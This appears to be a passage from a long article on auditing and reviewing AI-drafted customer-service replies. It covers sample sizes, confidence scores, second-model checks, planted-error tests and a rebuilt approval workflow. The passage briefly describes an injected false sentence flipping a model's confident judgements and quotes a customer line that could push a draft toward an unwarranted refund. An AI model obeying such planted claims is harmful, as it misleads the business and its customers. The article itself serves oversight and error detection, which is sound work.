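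But the test also fails many workflows that should pass. An AI with an error rate of 1%, which the shop should leave unreviewed, has only an 18% chance of producing 173 correct drafts in a row. Even at 0.5%, the chance is only 42%. The owner can reduce these false failures by auditing more drafts and allowing one error. Requiring at most one error in 274 audits gives the same 95% confidence, and an AI with an error rate of 0.5% passes 60% of the time. The owner has to choose the sample size and error limit before starting, because someone who extends the sample after every failure will eventually get a pass.

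An auditor should read the AI's drafts as they were before review. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that when a reviewer removes the bad cases, a clean record is evidence about the reviewer and not about the agent. A sample of sent replies would show the shop's escape rate of 2%, but the owner needs the AI's error rate, which is 5%.

The auditor must also be better at recognising errors than the ordinary reviewer. If the auditor recognises only 60% of them, the shop needs 289 clean audits instead of 173. An audit with the order record open and no queue waiting might take five minutes, so 173 audits would take about 14 hours. The reviewer spends that long on roughly 800 drafts, so a busy shop would soon recover the time if the review turned out to be unnecessary.

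The calculation assumes that each audited draft is an independent test. If half the sample comes from one week in which a courier lost a van, the auditor has mostly tested the same reply. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* makes the same point about an agent's repeated actions on one resource, and treats the formula's answer as a minimum. It also warns about running many such tests. An operator who tests 100 kinds of action at 95% confidence each could wrongly release about five of them.

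Lijo's own experiment shows how an audit can justify dropping a review. The AI that drafted the financial briefs made no natural errors in 140 of them. This puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence, under the 4.5% at which a full check became worthwhile. The AI reviewer checked every line of 20 of these briefs and corrected nothing, and the two-step process cost 2.2 times as much as having a stronger AI write the brief alone. The evidence is a little weaker than 140 briefs would normally provide, because they used only 20 sets of filings.

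### What restarts the count, and what spot checks can find

Factories had to decide how much to inspect long before AI. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes a plan by H. F. Dodge for goods on a conveyor belt. The inspector checks every item until a set number in a row are free of defects, then checks only a random fraction. At the first defect, the inspector goes back to checking everything.

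ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* (2011), an industrial standard that grew out of an American military one, adds two rules that are relevant to AI workflows. The first allows sampling only while production stays stable, and requires full inspection to resume after a significant change in materials or methods, or a stoppage of more than three working days. For the shop, a new AI model or an edited prompt is such a change. The 173 clean drafts came from the old model and prompt, and the new combination might make errors that the old one didn't. A new supplier, a new returns policy or a Christmas rush can have the same effect even if nobody edits the workflow.

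The standard also has a second inspector check a sample of the items the first has passed. If the second finds a defect, the first inspector's clean run restarts. n8n's rule has no such check, so an unbroken run of approvals counts in full even if nobody has checked the approver's decisions.

ASTM's tables give the length of the clean run for each sampling rate. To keep the long-run share of outgoing defects below 1.9% while inspecting one item in ten, the inspector needs 57 good items in a row. That is far fewer than 173 because the plan relies on the sampling to bring back full inspection when the error rate is high, rather than first establishing that the rate is low.

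The plan also assumes that the inspector recognises every defect. If 5% of the shop's drafts were wrong, about 1.6% of replies would go out wrong with a perfect inspector. With a reviewer who recognises 60% of the errors, about 3.8% of replies would go out wrong, because the reviewer would reach 57 apparently clean drafts too easily and return to full review too rarely.

Spot checks catch common errors sooner than rare ones. If the reviewer reads a random tenth of the drafts and recognises every error in them, an average of nine wrong replies will go out before the reviewer catches one. If the reviewer recognises only 60% of the errors in the sample, the average is about 16. The error rate doesn't change these averages, but it does affect how long the first catch takes. At 500 drafts a day, a reviewer who misses nothing in the sample would usually notice a fault affecting 5% of drafts within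 a day. A fault in one draft per thousand would take about three weeks on average.

With random sampling, reviewers mostly read drafts that are obviously fine. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) presents algorithms that send as few AI decisions as possible to an expert while keeping the share of errors that no expert reviews below a limit the operator sets. This guarantee holds even if the kind of decision changes over time. In the paper's experiments, the algorithms needed less expert review than other methods. The guarantee only covers whether an expert sees an error, and the expert still has to recognise it.

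A business can tolerate sending nine wrong delivery dates before it finds a fault, but it may not be able to tolerate sending nine refunds to strangers. For critical defects, ASTM lets the customer demand inspection of every item and bars three of its five sampling plans. It also requires enough staff nearby to resume full inspection quickly. A business that drops its review and moves the reviewer to other work full time can still run spot checks, but it may have nobody to read the drafts when a spot check fails.

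## Which changes make review catch more errors?

Vendors and researchers recommend changes to help businesses catch more errors with limited reviewer hours. Experiments support some of these changes, though most of those experiments used AI reviewers or small groups of people. The other recommendations have no experimental evidence.

### Sending fewer drafts to a person

A reviewer with 500 drafts a day has 31 seconds for each. The owner can give them more time per draft by letting some drafts go out unread, and the simplest way to choose which is by how much harm an error would do. For example, the reviewer might see every reply that promises money but none that only give a tracking number. Lijo's formula supports this, because it justifies longer checks for more serious errors. But the formula is only a calculation, and nobody seems to have tested such rules on real reviewers.

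Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, looked at 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, but none had adopted the risk-based screening that researchers have proposed. That count is already out of date, because two of the products, Claude Code and Codex, now have AI checks that decide some requests. The paper also cites a system in which an AI model wrote the safety rules and produced only 71% of the necessary ones. A shop has few actions it can't undo, so the owner can list them by hand instead.

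Routing by confidence needs no list. The drafting prompt tells the model to include a confidence score from 0 to 100, and a filter sends every draft below a chosen score to the reviewer. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* describes a 2026 prototype for insurance claims with a default threshold of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some errors would pass any such filter even if the scores were perfectly calibrated. For example, one in ten drafts scored 90 would be wrong, and a filter with a threshold of 80 would send none of them to the reviewer.

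Most models' stated confidence doesn't perfectly match their accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released in 2025 or earlier on several sets of questions. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. The gap was widest on hard questions. When the task was to guess a person's age at death to within a year, stated confidence was 34% and accuracy was about 10%. On easy tests, the models were underconfident. In the shop, the score would therefore be most misleading on the unusual questions that the model is most likely to get wrong.

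The confidence that newer models state is still an unreliable guide to their accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave recent flagship models a quiz on reading charts. OpenAI's model stated an average confidence of 97.9 and got 97.1% of the answers right. Google's stated 97.8 but got only 84.3% right, and a confidence filter would treat the two alike. On harder questions about a folder of financial documents, 120 of 167 wrong answers came with a confidence above 80 under the original automatic scoring, as did about half of the wrong answers under adjudicated scoring. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports that newer models aren't always better calibrated, and that one, Claude Opus 4.6, consistently understated its confidence. An owner who changes models therefore has to choose a new confidence threshold.

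A single sentence can also make a model confidently wrong. In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) had models extract facts from reports on cyberattacks, then added one sentence with a false attribution. That sentence reversed between 95.6% and 100% of the high-confidence judgements. A customer who writes "your colleague already agreed to a full refund" might have the same effect on a draft.

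*Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a score can be wrong as a probability and still be useful for sorting. Sorting works if wrong drafts tend to score lower than correct ones. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than a coin toss. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) measured this for data that GPT-4o had extracted from invoices. The model's stated confidence reached 69%, and asking it five times and counting the agreements reached 74%. A score that combined 40 signals, including how legible the scan was and whether two differently worded requests gave the same answer, reached 93%. The test had only 267 extracted values, and Kumar works for a company that processes financial documents.

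The table shows what would happen if these results carried over to the shop's 1,000 drafts, 50 of which are wrong. Reading all 1,000 at 31 seconds each takes about as long as reading 300 at 103 seconds each. The calculations are based on the assumptions that detection follows Lijo's curve, with an average of one minute to find an error, and that scores are normally distributed.

| What the reviewer reads | Wrong drafts among them | Errors caught | Wrong replies sent |
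|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 drafts, quickly | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 300 chosen at random | 15 | 12 | 38 |
| The 300 with the lowest stated confidence | 28 | 23 | 27 |
| The 300 with the lowest combined score | 46 | 38 | 12 |

Reviewing the drafts with the lowest stated confidence catches barely more errors than rushing through every draft, and it catches fewer when reviewers have more time. A reviewer with 64 seconds for every draft would catch 33 errors by reading them all, but only 27 by spending the same total time on the 300 least confident drafts. The combined score looks far better, but much of its strength came from the quality of scanned pages, which has no equivalent in a shop's emails. The closest substitute might be whether the order lookup returned a record.

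An owner who does use a threshold has to set it from drafts that somebody has already checked, and a small sample can lead to both more reviewing and more missed errors. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), an AI judge passes cases it is unsure of to a larger model. With 96 labelled cases to set the threshold, it typically passed on 32% and the error rate was 5.2%. With 384, it passed on 13% and the error rate was 2.9%. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) reports that when information from fitting the confidence score leaked into the choice of threshold, the error rate among accepted items was 12.7%, above the intended limit of 10%. Items from the same document also tend to be wrong together, so several hundred of them may provide only as much information as half that number of independent items.

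Confidence is therefore a reasonable way to decide which drafts the reviewer reads first. It is a poor reason to send a refund unread.

### Checks that a program can do first

Before a draft reaches the reviewer, the workflow can apply fixed rules that don't depend on anyone's confidence. It can check that the order number exists and belongs to the sender, that the refund is no larger than the payment, and that each link opens. The evidence for exact comparison is strong, since checking typed data by eye left about 30 times as many errors as having a computer compare two entries. But a rule tests only the condition it was written for, so it can miss a link that opens the wrong page or a valid order number that belongs to the customer's other order.

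A passed check can also reassure people too much. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants usually noticed a fault when an automatic check failed and a comment named the problem, but they didn't fix most of the faults that passed the checks. In six of the 71 cases in which faulty code passed, they did nothing beyond the required check. In another 23, they made a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work, which wouldn't necessarily have exposed the fault. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have revealed this, because the total should have been zero.

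Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a system should make clear what a passed check establishes and which requirements remain untested. They didn't test this suggestion, but the shop could follow it by adding one line to the review request: "Order number and delivery date match the database. Nobody has checked whether this answers the customer's question."

A second AI model can look for errors that no fixed rule covers. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had different models review 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. In the main comparison, Claude reviewed the work in a fresh session and found 56 of the 150 errors. GPT-5.4, from a different developer, found 64. Together they found 85 (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for two separate reviews by Claude.

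Both reviewers missed the other 65. If their misses had been independent, the pair would have found about 96 errors (64%) instead of 85. They found fewer because they both caught 35 of the same errors, and each was more likely than average to miss an error that the other had missed. A second reviewer doesn't help with an error that neither can recognise. Models from different companies may also fail to recognise the same errors, perhaps because they learn from similar text. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

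The improvement may not have come from using a different model. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, which may be the better reviewer. A program decided which errors each review had found, and nobody audited its decisions. Other pairings of the same reviews gave lower totals, as low as 45% for mixed pairs. The study also has a single author.

Second opinions also produce false alarms. About 70% of what the two reviewers reported matched no planted error, though some of it may have been real faults that were already there. Across all the reviewers from other developers, about 7% of false alarms were claims that a real feature or tool didn't exist, apparently because the reviewing model had no information about it. The shop might get the same false alarm about every product it has just started selling. Claude and GPT-5.4 each detected only about a fifth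 of missing content. A small, cheap model did no better than Claude checking its own work.

Machine checks may also leave people less able to work without them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI detection and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so lost skill is only one possible explanation. The shop would notice such a loss when the second model is unavailable and the reviewer has to judge the drafts alone.

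### Evidence that takes seconds to check

Showing reviewers the evidence beside the claim has better support than most changes. In the experiment with four approval prompts, people approved far fewer unsafe requests when they also saw the user's instructions and the agent's earlier steps. The best way to arrange the evidence is less clear.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first had 12 people judge finished answers from a web-browsing agent with three different displays. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different questions and only two wrong answers, so the ranking is tentative, but it fits people's habit of trusting an answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. For example, seeing in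 a flowchart that the agent visited the right website can lead people to miss that it read the wrong price there.

The fuller display described earlier, which the researchers built from the list of requirements, raised accuracy only from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With it, people who correctly spotted an error took 230 seconds instead of 271, but those who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

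The green check marks may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so the display showed a check mark even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. The shop should therefore take the evidence from the order database and the policy document, never from the model that wrote the draft. Sánchez likewise wants every claim to have a "receipt" that leads to its source document, but hasn't tested whether receipts help people find errors.

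Marking changed fields is sensible advice, but no one has tested it directly. If an AI step updates a customer's record, showing the reviewer "address: 14 Mill Road → 41 Mill Road" lets them check the change without first having to find it in the new record.

### Answering first, and asking a second person

An employee who reads the draft before looking up the order already has the draft's answer in mind. Dissanayake and colleagues cite two studies of making people think about a problem before or while they get an AI's help. But the teaching experts who rated each video before they saw the AI's scores still caught only 44% of the planted errors. No group saw the scores first, so the experiment doesn't show whether rating first helped.

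The shop could try this on refunds. In a first request, the employee would see only the customer's email and the order, and would enter how much the customer is owed. A filter would then compare that figure with the one in the draft. This takes nearly as long as writing the reply, so it makes sense only where a mistake is expensive.

Two reviewers sound like an obvious improvement. If each catches 60% of errors, each misses 40%, and if their misses are independent, both miss

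0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

so together they catch 84%. But people who miss an error often miss it for the same reason. If r is the correlation between their misses, both miss

0.16 + r × 0.24

of the errors. Working backwards from Song's totals gives a correlation of about 0.31 for the two AI reviewers. No comparable figure for two people checking AI drafts was at hand for the table, so its rows are only possibilities.

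| How the two reviewers' misses are related | Both miss | At least one catches |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16% | 84% |
| Correlated like those of Song's two AI reviewers | 23% | 77% |
| Neither can recognise 30% of errors; independent on the rest | 31% | 69% |
| Identical | 40% | 60% |

All 12 teaching experts missed the same mistake about cell division, a small example of the pattern in the last row. For results near the top row, the second reviewer should know different things from the first. A shop might pair someone who knows the stock with someone who knows the returns policy. The pair could even beat 84% if each reliably caught what the other missed.

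The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's verdict. Song mentions an earlier pilot in which AI reviewers who could see previous conclusions simply agreed with them, and people may do the same. If either reviewer can stop a draft, adding a second one also increases false alarms. If each wrongly stops 4% of correct drafts and their mistakes are independent, the pair would stop about 74 of the 950 correct drafts, compared with 38 for one reviewer.

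Rotating reviewers has the least evidence behind it. Gan and Gan list it as an established response to the risks of automation, but say its value depends on whether it preserves people's measured ability to find errors.

### Planting errors on purpose

The owner can check whether the other changes work by seeding errors into the review queue, though seeding doesn't itself improve the catch rate. Someone takes drafts known to be correct, alters some of them by changing a date or promising an excluded refund, and mixes them all into the queue. The share of altered drafts that the reviewer objects to estimates the catch rate, and the share of unaltered drafts that the reviewer objects to estimates the false-alarm rate. Gan and Gan recommend recording both.

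Measuring a reviewer's catch rate requires a fairly large sample of seeded errors. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 may have a true catch rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%. If the reviewer catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%.

Seeding can also reveal whether a reviewer makes good use of an AI check. Gan and Gan use signal detection theory, in which the squares of two sensitivities add up if their evidence is independent. The shop's reviewer has a sensitivity of 2.0. Suppose the second model, tested alone on the same drafts, has 1.5. Together they should reach

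√(2.0² + 1.5²) = 2.5

which at the same false-alarm rate means a catch rate of 77% instead of 60%. If the reviewer catches only 65% with the model's help, the two may be noticing the same things, or the reviewer may be deferring to the model when it is wrong. The calculation assumes that the model gives a graded score. A plain pass or fail carries less information, so some shortfall is normal.

The estimates apply only to the kinds of error that someone planted. Among the faults that Dissanayake and colleagues used, people fixed 8% of one kind and 75% of another, so an owner who plants easy errors will overestimate how many errors review catches. Planting mistakes that customers or audits have reported is safer than inventing them, but the test will still omit any kind of error that nobody has noticed yet.

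Telling reviewers what they missed may help them catch more errors. Halfway through the same experiment, participants saw how they had done on their first three tasks. They fixed 27.8% of the hidden faults before this feedback and 51.4% after it. More of their checks were then relevant to the task, and they more often understood the results, though they didn't check more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since every participant got the feedback.

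The extra alertness may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this is a hint at most, but it suggests that planting one error a week won't keep a reviewer alert all week.

### The shop's workflow, rebuilt

In Zapier, the owner could combine these changes as follows:

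1. A customer's email starts the Zap, which looks up the order. If the lookup finds nothing, Paths sends the email to an employee and no AI drafts a reply, so no model can invent the missing details.
2. ChatGPT writes the draft and also lists its order number, delivery date and any refund amount as separate fields. Filters compare these with the database. This is the change with the firmest evidence, although the list can omit something that the draft says.
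3. Every draft that promises money, makes an exception or failed a comparison goes to a reviewer. The argument for sorting by stakes is arithmetic. Stated confidence only decides which of the remaining drafts the reviewer reads first.
4. A second model from another developer reads the draft with the customer's email and the returns policy. The reviewer sees its objections but no approval, because a pass might make them relax. Song's experiment supports the second model, while hiding its approval is a guess. An owner who finds that most objections are groundless should drop this step.
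5. The Request Approval step shows the customer's email, the order record and the relevant part of the policy, all taken directly from their sources, with the draft and a line on what the filters didn't check. The experiment on approval prompts supports adding the context, but nobody has tested the extra line.
6. For large refunds, a second Request Approval step goes to a person with different knowledge, who doesn't see the first decision. The benefit depends on how far their misses overlap.
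7. Both steps stop the run after a decline or a timeout, and Gmail sends the edited text. A last filter blocks any draft that the owner has marked as seeded, so that a planted error can't reach a customer even if the reviewer approves it.

In n8n, "send and wait" would replace Request Approval, and the builder would add the branches for rejected and unanswered drafts.

Nobody has tested the whole arrangement, and the gains from its parts can't be added together. Suppose that, as before, 20 of the shop's 50 wrong drafts have a wrong date, 20 misapply the returns policy and ten leave something out. The filters could stop all 20 wrong dates, but the reviewer would have caught about 15 of those without them. If nothing else improved, about 21 wrong replies would go out instead of 25. If the policy text and a better-informed reviewer also raised the catch rate for policy errors from 31% to 60%,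 the number would fall to 15.

The owner can test whether that happens by planting policy errors before and after the change. Distinguishing a 60% catch rate from a 75% one takes about 150 planted errors in each period. At ten a week, that is more than half a year of testing across both periods. A rise from 31% to 60% is easier to detect, and about 45 errors in each period would usually be enough.
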